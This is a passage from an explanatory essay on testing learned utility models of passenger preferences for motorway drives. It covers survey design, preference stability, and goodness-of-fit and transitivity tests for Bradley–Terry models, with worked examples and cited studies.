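Such pairs are good for learning but bad for testing, partly because even a good model scores poorly on them. In the motorway example, the closest pair is the tailgater and the parked car, for which the model predicts a split of 53% to 47%. Even if the model were exactly right, its prediction of an answer to that pair would be correct only 53% of the time, compared with an average of 59% over all six pairs.

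The selection also depends on the model under test. The earlier merge model predicted that 90% of people would prefer the car that waits on the slip road to the one that merges behind the lorry. A rule that selects pairs with near-even predictions would rank that pair near the bottom, so nobody would discover that the prediction was wrong. Even for learning, the value of selecting questions this way depends on the assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary, according to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). Researchers can still use this selection to fit a model, as long as they test the model on other pairs.

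The order in which people see the options also affects their choices. Suppose that one person in five picks whichever drive they see first, and that the other four in five split 58% to 42% in favour of the brisk drive, B, over the cautious drive, A. Then 66% choose B if everyone sees it first, but only 46% do if everyone sees A first, so the group seems to prefer A. Showing each order to half of them gives 56%, which puts B ahead but understates its lead. Researchers who record the order can also see the 20-point difference and correct for it.

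Written options need similar care. Health economists have long dealt with this in discrete choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments or services with different attributes. *Treatment preferences of patients with relapsed or refractory multiple myeloma* describes one such survey, in which researchers randomised the order of the attributes so that no benefit or risk gained weight just by coming first.

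Researchers must also decide whether to let people call two drives equally good. Suppose that 35 people prefer B, 25 prefer A and 40 have no preference. If the survey forces a choice and the 40 split evenly, B wins by 55 to 45. If the researchers discard ties, as Mo and colleagues do, B gets 58% of the remaining answers. That matches the model's prediction but leaves out the 40 people who had no preference. Recording ties keeps this information, although some people may choose a tie to avoid a hard question.

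In the myeloma survey, patients had to choose between two treatments and could then indicate that they would have taken neither. A passenger who picks the tailgating drive over the parked car might likewise want neither. Comparisons alone cannot reveal this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between utilities.

Asking people the same question twice can also show whether a split result comes from stable differences between people or from each person wavering. If 58 people in 100 choose B over A, perhaps 58 always prefer B and 42 always prefer A, or perhaps all 100 waver and each chooses B 58% of the time. One round of answers would look the same in both cases. In a second round, everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about 51% would in the second (0.58² + 0.42²). Fitting separate utilities to two groups would help a great deal in the first case but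 not at all in the second.

*Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments, recommends leaving such repeats out of the analysis. It also notes that an inconsistent answer does not violate random utility theory, the family of models (including Bradley–Terry) in which chance plays a part in each choice.

A dominated pair, in which one option is better on every feature, tests whether people understand the task and pay attention. For example, drive E might score 0.1 lower than drive B on gap, lane-keeping, comfort and progress, so anyone who wants more of each should choose B.

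### When people fail a check

Choosing E over B is not always a sign of carelessness. E's utility is 4.84, only 0.8 below B's, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 31% of people will choose E.

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, compared predictions of this kind with real answers. They reviewed 112 health experiments from 2015, found dominance tests in 28, and obtained details of about half of those from the original researchers. Depending on the study, between 0% and 21% of people chose the supposedly worse option. The highest figure came from a test in which neither option was dominant, and no other study exceeded 10%. Fewer people chose the dominated option than the fitted model predicted in seven of the 14 pairs they analysed, and more people did in two. In the other five, the numbers agreed within chance.

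People often seem to notice a dominated option more reliably than the model assumes. If only 3 people in 100 chose E, rather than 31, the result would be evidence against the utility model and for the reliability of people's choices.

Even so, 46% of the studies with a dominance test excluded participants who failed it. Tervonen and colleagues warn that those who fail may have lower health literacy or numeracy, so excluding them makes the sample less representative. Some may also fail for a reason the researchers did not foresee, such as taking a high price as a sign of good care. In the ten studies that checked, the exclusions made no real difference to the fitted models.

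In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) asked people about their unexpected answers. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed a check, and about 40% of those 34 gave reasons other than ignoring part of the question or using a shortcut. The researchers recommend treating a failure as an unexpected response that deserves a closer look.

Repeats and dominated pairs are also poor at identifying careless individuals. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, added both checks to four new surveys and compared them with root likelihood, the typical probability that a fitted model gives to a person's actual answers. Root likelihood needs no extra questions, and it did considerably better in all but one scenario.

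Root likelihood has a drawback for testing a model, however, because a low score can mean either that someone answered carelessly or that they have clear preferences the model cannot represent. If researchers remove everyone with a low score and then test the same model on those who remain, they discard some of the best evidence against it. Checks that do not depend on the model are worth adding, as long as researchers use them to describe the whole group and not to exclude individuals.

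Few studies report checks of whether stated preferences are steady. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019) reports a common set of tests that 21 researchers ran on 55 data sets. The stability test, which compares answers to a repeated question, had the highest failure rate.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

One repeat can show that some answers change, but measuring how steady each person is takes many repeats. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

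Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers intended three of these to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten by ten years. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patients.

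Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

| Repeated questions | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to be obvious | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Meant to divide people | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer when a question was repeated. On the contested questions, individuals ranged from giving the same answer every time to splitting their answers evenly.

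A person with 86% stability on a question chooses the same patient 86% of the time. If their answers are independent, any two will match only about 76% of the time. No model could predict their answers to that question with more than 86% accuracy, however well it captured their values.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes in people's answers. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated questions. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one question, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for the usual one.

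The changes were more common when the choice was close. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that, on the contested questions, people answered more consistently when the two patients' fitted scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). One would expect this under Bradley–Terry. The check is partly circular, though, because the fit included the repeated answers, so wavering over a question pulls the fitted scores of its two patients together.

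Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult questions reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options. These answers are also the least steady, so a method that seeks out close pairs to learn quickly will collect many answers that the same person might reverse a week later.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. When the models were random forests, two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. By this measure, people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of their sessions, while each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers. Simulated participants who followed a fixed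 rule without error reached only 88% agreement between sessions, so the small samples could account for more than half of the disagreement within a person.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But their simulated participants made no random errors. A person with fixed weights who sometimes chose inconsistently between nearly equal options would also fall below 88%, so the gap is consistent with either explanation.

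Stability can be much lower than in the kidney studies. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports that only 57.9% of choices matched when one question was repeated, although each option's share of the total hardly changed. A utility for the whole group could still pass a test on such data, but any one participant's choices would be a very unsteady standard for a utility meant to represent her alone.

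The kidney studies were small, and their participants were mostly in the United States and had no personal stake in the answers, so the figures may not carry over to driving. The pattern is still useful for designing a test. When one drive is clearly better, a single answer per person is probably enough. When two drives are close, one answer may not be the one the person usually gives, so researchers should ask more than once and compare the model's predicted probability that the person prefers a drive with the share of answers that choose it.

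### What people say and what they do

A person can give the same answer every time and then act differently. Health researchers can check for this because some participants in choice experiments later face the real choice, such as whether to get vaccinated.

*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of ten such studies. Models fitted to stated choices correctly identified 89% of the people who went on to accept a product or service, but only 52% of those who declined it. In an earlier analysis of six studies, *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018), the figures were 88% and 34%. In both analyses, the models wrongly predicted that many people would accept. One likely reason is that people who agree to something in a survey don't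 have to follow through.

How useful these predictions are depends on how many people accept. If 50 people in 100 accept, the model would get about 70 predictions right, based on the more recent figures, while assuming that everyone accepts would get 50 right. If 80 accept, the model would get about 82 right and the assumption would get 80.

The averages also hide large differences between studies. The uncertainty range for the 52% runs from 32% to 72%. Stated choices more reliably identified people who accepted prevention, such as screening and vaccination, than people who accepted treatment. None of the studies checked whether the trade-offs in people's answers, such as how much they would pay for a better service, matched the trade-offs they made in practice. This is the most important gap for a utility over drives, because its weights are trade-offs. A passenger comparing two drives is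 also making a different kind of choice from someone deciding whether to take up a service.

Behaviour is not a simple standard either. A driver who stays behind a lorry for ten minutes may like to keep a long gap, or may have had no chance to overtake. To infer a preference from this behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about the driver's options, beliefs and mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result showing that, without further assumptions, even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out that a person is trying to get what they want least.

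So if a utility fails to predict what people do, that refutes the claim that passengers will choose the car that uses it, but it doesn't refute a developer who claims only that the utility matches what people say.

### Reading preferences from signals

A car could also try to learn what passengers like without asking them. In Mo and colleagues' framework, the car receives an emotion score for the passenger throughout the trip, which in practice might come from a cabin monitoring system. The researchers assume that a passenger prefers whichever trip has the higher average score. Passengers therefore don't have to remember and compare whole trips.

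The assumption is strong. Suppose a passenger's score on a one-minute trip is 8 for 50 seconds and 2 for the ten seconds when the car brakes hard, for an average of 7. On another trip, the score stays at 6.5. The rule records a preference for the first trip because its average is higher, but a passenger who remembers the braking might well choose the second.

Mo and colleagues did not test whether people's stated preferences are steady enough, because their three passengers were simulated and formulas produced the emotion scores. Alice cares only about speed. Bob trades speed against acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey likes speed until her motion sickness reaches a threshold, and then her score drops by more than a thousand points. The researchers simulated each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. After learning, the average score on four test drives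 improved in seven of the nine cases.

The worst result was for Zoey with high susceptibility. She was over the threshold for 7.75 seconds on one of her four test drives, which pulled her average over all four from 0.746 down to −33.25. For the simulated Zoey, this is a disaster by definition. With a real passenger, we would have to ask whether those eight queasy seconds outweighed everything else about the trip.

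Brain signals raise the same problem. Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019), in *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, recorded the brain activity of 11 people as they watched pairs of videos of a robot arm. They could identify the preferred movement from the recordings about as well as from button presses. But the participants were judging the movements against a reference path, not by their own taste. The researchers needed to train their classifier on which movement each person judged better, so when a button press disagreed with the label calculated from the reference path, they used the button press. Signals can replace some of the questions, but in this study the researchers still relied on stated answers to interpret them.

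### Are preferences the right standard at all?

The difficulties so far concern how to find out what people prefer, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a preference always exists to be found. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. The same passenger may pick the brisk drive when they have a train to catch and the cautious drive when a child is in the back seat. A comparison records which drive the passenger picked but not why, so it does little to predict how they would choose in a new situation.

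They add that some values may have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. A utility cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

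Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. This resembles a hierarchical model with attributes and weights, except that the weights can change with the context and some pairs can remain unranked. They also doubt that features can capture every value. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do.

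The repeated kidney questions do not settle whether people construct their preferences, because answers to close questions would be unsteady whether people built their preferences afresh each time or reported fixed preferences with some noise. Evidence that the survey itself can move answers in a particular direction is more informative. *Guidance or Misdirection?* reviews research on the tutorials and practice questions that come before many choice experiments. These can change the measured preferences as well as the amount of random error. For example, practice questions can anchor people on the first values they see, which changes the estimate of how much they would pay for an improvement.

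Collecting more answers tends to cancel out random errors, but it does not remove a shift that the practice questions cause in everyone's answers. If the drives in those questions all had very short gaps between cars, a middling gap might look generous to every participant, and recruiting ten times as many participants would only measure the distorted preference more precisely. Researchers can measure this effect by giving different groups different practice questions and comparing their answers.

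A defender of these tests can accept much of the objection. Suppose a developer claims that a utility predicts which of two motorway drives passengers will say they prefer. That claim can be true even if the passengers form their preferences while watching, because such preferences can still be predictable. The developer only has to specify the people, drives and question the claim covers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks without sharp moral or practical dilemmas, where people are willing to weigh one value against another. They mention travel planning, in which people trade time against comfort. Choosing between two ordinary motorway drives seems close to this, unlike choosing whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash.

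Their other objection is harder to answer because it concerns how the developer uses the utility after the test. They argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on, since an individual's preferences may be unacceptable to others. Passengers who are late for work might consistently say they prefer the tailgating drive. A utility that ranked it first would match their stated preferences, but the driver in front would still have good reason to object.

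## Do the answers fit any single utility, and do they fit this one?

Suppose researchers show passengers the four motorway drives and collect 50 answers for each of the six pairs. Every answer comes from a different person, so all 300 are independent. The cautious drive, A, beats the brisk drive, B, 30 to 20. It beats the tailgating drive, C, 45 to 5 and the parked car, D, 40 to 10. B beats C 40 to 10 and D 32 to 18, and D beats C 30 to 20.

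The learned utility puts B first, at 5.64, and A second, at 5.30, so it disagrees with these passengers about the best drive. But a result of 30 to 20 can be luck, and a real disagreement can have more than one cause. Goodness-of-fit tests help to separate the causes by checking three claims:

- some set of utilities, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, explains the answers;
- a utility of the hierarchical form explains them, given suitable weights;
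- the learned utility explains them, with the weights it already has.

If only the learned weights fail, new weights may be enough. If the hierarchical form fails, the developer needs other features or another way of combining them. If no set of utilities fits the answers, retraining cannot help, and either the choice model is wrong or the answers do not come from one scale of preference. Researchers test each claim by treating it as the null hypothesis and calculating how often chance alone would put the answers at least this far from the predictions if the claim were true.

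### Measuring the misfit

Suppose n people compare a pair, O of them choose the first drive, and the model gives that choice a probability of p. The Pearson chi-square adds up, over all pairs,

X² = Σ (O − np)² / (np(1 − p))

The denominator is the variance of O under the model, so each pair contributes about 1 on average if the model is right and nobody has fitted it to these answers. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

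G² = 2 Σ [O log(O / np) + (n − O) log((n − O) / (n − np))]

It compares the model's likelihood with the highest possible likelihood, which comes from fitting a separate probability to every pair. The two statistics are usually close.

The cutoff above which the statistic is too large depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of pairs minus the number of quantities the researchers fitted to the same answers. With six pairs, fitting four utilities leaves three degrees of freedom, because only the differences between utilities matter, so the four count as three fitted quantities. Testing the learned utility leaves all six, as long as its weights came from other data. If the model is right, the statistic exceeds 7.8 (with three degrees of freedom) or 12.6 (with six) by chance in only 5% of surveys.

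Maximum likelihood gives A a utility of 0.95, B 0.39, D −0.39 and C −0.95, with the average set to zero.

| Pair | Chose the first drive | Best-fitting utilities predict | Learned utility predicts | Learned utility's share of X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | 31.9 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| A over C | 45 | 43.5 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| A over D | 40 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| B over C | 40 | 39.6 | 31.1 | 6.7 |
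| B over D | 32 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| C over D | 20 | 18.1 | 26.7 | 3.7 |

For the best-fitting utilities, X² is 1.5 on three degrees of freedom. Chance would produce at least that much misfit in 68% of surveys, so these answers give no reason to doubt that they reflect a single utility. For the learned utility, X² is 53.9 on six degrees of freedom, and chance would produce at least that much misfit in fewer than one in a billion surveys.

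The last column of the table shows where the learned utility goes wrong. The three pairs that include A contribute 43.5 of the 53.9, while the prediction for B against D is almost perfect. Shifted so that they also average zero, the learned utilities are 0.03 for A, 0.37 for B, −0.13 for C and −0.27 for D. B and D are about right, but the cautious drive is 0.9 too low and the tailgating drive is 0.8 too high.

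The likelihood-ratio statistic can compare nested models, where one is a special case of the other. The difference between their G² values has as many degrees of freedom as the larger model has extra quantities to fit. For example, the learned utility might have the right proportions but understate how decisive passengers are. Multiplying all four utilities by the best-fitting constant, about 1.6, tests this. It lowers G² from 60.0 to 56.4, a drop of 3.7 (before rounding), which is just short of the 5% cutoff of 3.8 for one extra quantity. Letting all the utilities vary freely lowers G² to 1.5. The mistake is therefore in the utilities of the drives relative to each other, which rescaling does not fix.

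### Testing the hierarchical form

The motorway model has three top-level weights, and four drives have only three independent differences in utility. If the weights can take any value, the hierarchy can match the best-fitting utilities exactly, which leaves no degrees of freedom to test it with. But the weights that produce this match are 9.3 for safety, −15.9 for comfort and −3.0 for progress. The negative weights would mean that passengers strongly dislike comfort and prefer to make less progress, which is implausible.

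The test becomes a real one if the weights may not be negative. For these four drives, any weighted sum of the features with no negative weights must satisfy

6 U(A) + U(C) ≤ 3.5 (U(B) + U(D))

In the best-fitting utilities, the left side is 4.8 and the right side is 0. The best model that satisfies the inequality has a G² of 16.3, which is 14.8 worse than free utilities. Because there is only one inequality, the 5% cutoff for the difference is 2.7, and a difference as large as 14.8 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 surveys. Changing the 0.7 and 0.3 inside the safety score cannot help, because the inequality would still hold with different weights.

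A's scores are almost halfway between B's and D's, so a weighted sum can put A well above both only with a very large weight on the gap. That weight would put the tailgating drive much further below B than passengers put it.

Putting the progress scores through a curve would remove the problem. Suppose the first bit of progress matters most, so that scores of 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 count as 0, 0.7, 0.95 and 1.0. Weights of 5.3 for safety, 2.7 for progress and nothing for comfort then give an X² of 1.9. The curve is plausible, because passengers want to arrive but care less about arriving early. But it was chosen after seeing the answers, and with only four drives a flexible enough curve can match almost anything, so the developer would have to test it on new drives.

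### Transitivity and cycles

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. Hamilton and colleagues call this strong assumption the transitivity of odds. In the survey, the first two odds are 1.5 and 4, so the odds of A over C should be about 6, or 86% of answers. The observed odds were 9, or 90%, but 50 answers are too few to distinguish 86% from 90%.

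A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, then the share who prefer A to C is at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the share who prefer A to C be at least half. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can score the preferred option in every pair higher if and only if the preferences are transitive. A utility that meets this standard can still mispredict the percentage for every pair.

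Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the classic check in 1940, which is to count the triples in which the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The survey's four drives make four triples, and none is a cycle, since the majorities all agree with the order A, B, D, C.

Careful answers can also produce cycles. This can happen when answers are pooled from people who each have a consistent order, or when one person judges each pair on a different attribute. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds artificial cycles in the second way, using ratings of chatbot answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each answer beats the next on one quality, and the last beats the first on another. The priority ordering with margins produced a cycle among the motorway drives in the same way.

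Finding no cycle is weak evidence that there is none, because a test that assumes transitivity may fail to reject it for lack of data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, and rejects it only if every possible cycle fits the answers badly.

A cycle among A, B and D would exist if, among all passengers, at least half preferred B to A and at least half preferred D to B, since a clear majority prefers A to D. The cycle that best fits the answers has an even split on both pairs. Replacing the observed shares of 60% and 64% with even splits raises the likelihood-ratio statistic by 2.0 for the first pair and 4.0 for the second, 6.0 in all. Of the other three triples, one gives the same total and two give more. All four totals exceed Toyoda's 5% cutoff, which is 4.23 for any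 number of items, so the survey is positive evidence that the majorities are transitive. With 30 answers per pair in the same proportions, the smallest total would have been 3.6, and the survey would not have settled the question.

### The linear part and the cyclic part

Counting cycles ignores the sizes of the majorities. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) takes them into account by splitting any set of pairwise preferences into a linear part and a cyclic part. The linear part consists of the differences between scores, which are chosen by least squares so that these differences fit the data as closely as possible. The cyclic part is the remainder. The paper calls the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because a large remainder means the data have no good overall ranking.

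Applying the split to the survey's log-odds, with each pair weighted equally, gives nearly the same scores as before. The remainder is a small cycle of four, in which the log-odds of A over C are 0.2 higher than the scores imply, as are those of C over D, D over B, and B over A. This cycle accounts for less than 2% of the total sum of squares.

Jiang and colleagues also divide the cyclic part into cycles among three options and longer cycles that can't be built from three-way ones. If the three-way cycles dominate, the ranking may be unreliable for options close together in it but still reliable for options far apart. Their example is a group of gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, a car planner's utility might reliably separate careful driving from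 tailgating but not one careful drive from another.

Preferences can have a cyclic part even when the majorities form no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows this with three items. The linear part puts the first item 1 above the second, the second 1 above the third, and the first 2 above the third. The cyclic part adds 1 to each of the first two differences and subtracts 1 from the last, so the totals are 2, 2 and 1. If these are log-odds, 88% of people prefer the first item to the second, 88% prefer the second to the third, and 73% prefer the first to the third. The majorities are transitive, and the Kendall–Smith count is zero. But no utilities can produce these shares under Bradley–Terry, which requires the last difference to equal the sum of the first two, or 4. In this family of examples, the majorities form a cycle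 only when the cyclic part is more than twice as strong as the linear part.

### A test for the cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues gave no rule for how large a remainder is too large. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn it into a formal test. Each comparison in their main setting yields a number, such as a winning margin in sport or a rating of how much better one drive is. They fit scores μ by least squares and calculate

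R = Σ n_ij (mean_ij − (μ_i − μ_j))²

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between items i and j, and mean_ij is their average result. If scores explain everything and the errors are normal, R behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The number of variables is the number of compared pairs minus K − 1, where K is the number of items. This is the same subtraction as in the driving survey, where 6 − 3 left three. Researchers can simulate the cutoff.

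The subtraction also explains why some surveys can never reveal a misfit. Suppose the passengers had compared only A with B, B with C, and C with D. We could then choose the three differences in utility to match any three answers, so R would be zero whatever the passengers said. The fitted utilities would also predict a preference between A and D, but the passengers' true preference could be the opposite and R would still be zero. Singh and Davidov prove that this happens whenever the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they connect all the items without closing a loop. Comparing every new drive with one reference drive also makes a tree, so it can't test whether a single utility fits the answers, however many people take part.

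When data are collected for a learned utility, a program sometimes cuts two new clips for every question, so no clip appears twice and the comparisons never form a loop. A developer can use such data to test a particular formula over features, because the same features describe every clip, but not to test whether any utility at all would fit the answers. That test requires comparisons that form loops within a small set of clips.

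Singh and Davidov measured the power of the general test, R, meaning how often it detects a real misfit. With 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping three-way cycles, R detected the misfit 82% of the time. A version of the Kendall–Smith count that uses the margins detected it 50% of the time, and the original count 8%, hardly better than the 5% expected by chance. When they set a rival test, the F-test, to look for exactly the right three cycles, it detected weak cycles 71% of the time, against 37% for R. Both tests detected stronger cycles more than 99% of the time. When the F-test was set to look for the wrong cycles, its power on the strong ones fell to 35%. R is therefore the safer choice for anyone who does not already know which cycles to look for.

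Including pairs with few comparisons can hide a misfit. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had at most five. The test detected a single weak cycle 11% of the time when it used every pair, and 68% of the time when it used only the pairs with at least 10 comparisons. The pairs with few comparisons added noise and degrees of freedom but no information about the cycle.

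With many items and one comparison per pair, the test requires researchers to know in advance either the size of the random error or which items to suspect. In simulations with six suspect items and comparisons for only a third of all pairs, power fell from 43% with 30 items to 31% with 200. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that finding the suspect items may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

### What a rejection means: basketball

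Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of American professional basketball between 2015 and 2025, leaving out the season that COVID-19 disrupted, and rejected a single scale of team strength in all nine. The p-value, the chance of a misfit at least this large if the scale were right, was 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in every other season.

The follow-up analysis gives little support to the idea that basketball is like rock, paper, scissors, with some styles of play beating others in a circle. Using a looser method based on win counts, the researchers identified the teams involved in cycles each season, 12 of the 30 in 2023–24. Teams involved in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. Two teams meet only a few times a season, so luck alone must create many of these cycles.

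Changes in strength are another possible cause. If a team loses its best player in January, no fixed score describes it both before and after. In their companion paper, Singh and Davidov treat such changes as a departure from the model but not as true cyclicality, though the rejection looks the same in either case. A passenger survey that runs through the first snow of winter could produce a misfit for the same reason, even if everybody's preferences were transitive on any given day.

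### Tests for yes-or-no answers

Most preference data record only which option won. For such data, Singh and Davidov suggest an extension that replaces the difference in scores with the Bradley–Terry probability and the average margin with the share of wins. Unlike Pearson's statistic, theirs does not divide by p(1 − p). Pearson's division accounts for the fact that shares near 95% vary much less between samples than shares near 50%, so the same five-point error is stronger evidence of misfit near 95%. Preliminary experiments went well, but they consider the extension not fully satisfactory because it ignores the yes-or-no nature of the data. The Pearson and likelihood-ratio tests are already adequate for a few drives with many answers each, but large, sparse data still lack a satisfactory test.

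Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how small a departure any test could detect. They measure the departure roughly as the typical difference between the true probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. "Minimax" means that they judge a test by its worst case, over all the models it ought to accept and all those it ought to reject. If people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Four times as many answers per pair would halve it, and so would four times as many drives. (More drives also mean more pairs, so the second route costs about 16 times as many answers in total.)

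This result depends on independent answers, probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1, and a well-connected set of comparisons. The test statistic uses only pairs with at least two answers. Makur and Singh point out that no test is possible for pairs that nobody compared, since any probability would be consistent with the data.

Their set-up is useful for surveys because it treats "A against B" and "B against A" as separate questions. In sport, this allows for a home team's advantage, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. In a survey, the drive that people see first can have the same kind of advantage. In the earlier example, where one person in five picks whichever drive they see first, B gets 66% of the answers when it comes first, and A gets 54% when it comes first. These shares add up to 120%, but under the Bradley–Terry model they would add up to 100%. The test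 counts this as a misfit, which researchers would miss if they merged the two orders before testing.

Makur and Singh also prove that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average share of wins. For a fixed number of answers per pair, the smallest departure that a test can detect is of the same order, so a misfit can start to change the ranking at about the size where it becomes detectable.

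### Is the utility wrong, or the formula?

If no set of utilities fits the answers under Bradley–Terry, the problem may be the curve that turns utility differences into probabilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per item but learns the curve from the data, requiring only that it never falls and that it treats the two options symmetrically. The method fits the scores with the usual curve, then fits the best non-decreasing curve to those scores, and repeats. If the learned curve removes most of the misfit, a single utility may still be adequate.

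The method predicts results and does not give a p-value. Yamasaki tried it on English football, American baseball and professional tennis. It improved the predicted win probabilities in football and baseball when there were few pairs to learn from, and more widely in tennis, which had 457 players. In simulations, too many rounds of refitting made predictions worse because the curve began to follow noise. A flexible curve always reduces the misfit on the answers used to fit it, so the improvement counts only if it also appears on answers that were not used in the fit.

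A more general test works for any curve. If each option has one score plus independent noise of the same kind, the choice probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) measures how far answers fall short of that condition on average and compares the shortfall with what a single ordering would produce by chance. The researchers asked seven language models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, in both presentation orders and with several wordings. The test rejected a single ordering in nearly all cases, and significant violations remained within a single wording and presentation order.

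Their alternative is a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ordering. They also fitted it to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One ordering, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which protected doctors and executives at their expense, accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. A developer whose pooled data fail every test for a single utility may therefore have several groups of passengers whose answers, taken separately, would pass.

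Chawla and colleagues note that noise correlated between comparisons can look the same as a mixture. They also found several orderings on questions with a correct answer, where a difference in values can't be the explanation. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. When people's answers fail the test, some people may likewise have misjudged the distances in the video. Showing them the drives again from a better angle would be an easy check to try before fitting more utilities.

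### How many answers, and from how many people

If the proportions of answers stay fixed, the chi-square statistic grows linearly with the number of answers, so the test result depends on the size of the survey as well as on the model.

| Answers per pair | Learned utility (cutoff 12.6) | Best-fitting utilities (cutoff 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8, passes | 0.3, passes |
| 50 | 53.9, fails | 1.5, passes |
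| 300 | 323, fails | 9.0, fails |

With ten answers per pair, the learned utility would pass, even though it gives the wrong drive the higher value and predicts that 54% of people will choose A over C when 90% do. A pass can therefore mean only that there was little data. A developer who reports one should also report how large a misfit the survey could detect, which is easy to find by simulating answers from a model that is wrong by a known amount. With very few answers, or with predictions near 0 or 1, the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation, so simulation should also replace the standard cutoffs.

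With 300 answers per pair, even the best-fitting utilities fail the test. Their largest error is for B against D, where they predict 68% and the observed share is 64%. An error of this size would hardly matter to anyone choosing between drives. Real preferences almost certainly depart a little from any simple formula, so a large enough survey will reject every model, including the useful ones. At that point, a developer learns more from the size of the largest errors than from the p-value. The developer can also decide beforehand how much error is tolerable and test whether the misfit exceeds it.

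All these figures assume independent answers. Suppose the 50 answers to each pair had come from five people who each answered ten times. If everyone always repeated their first answer, the survey would contain only five independent answers per pair, and the correct value for the learned utility would be 5.4, not 53.9, so it would pass. More generally, the variance of each count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person to the same question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, which reduces 53.9 to 9.8, still below the cutoff.

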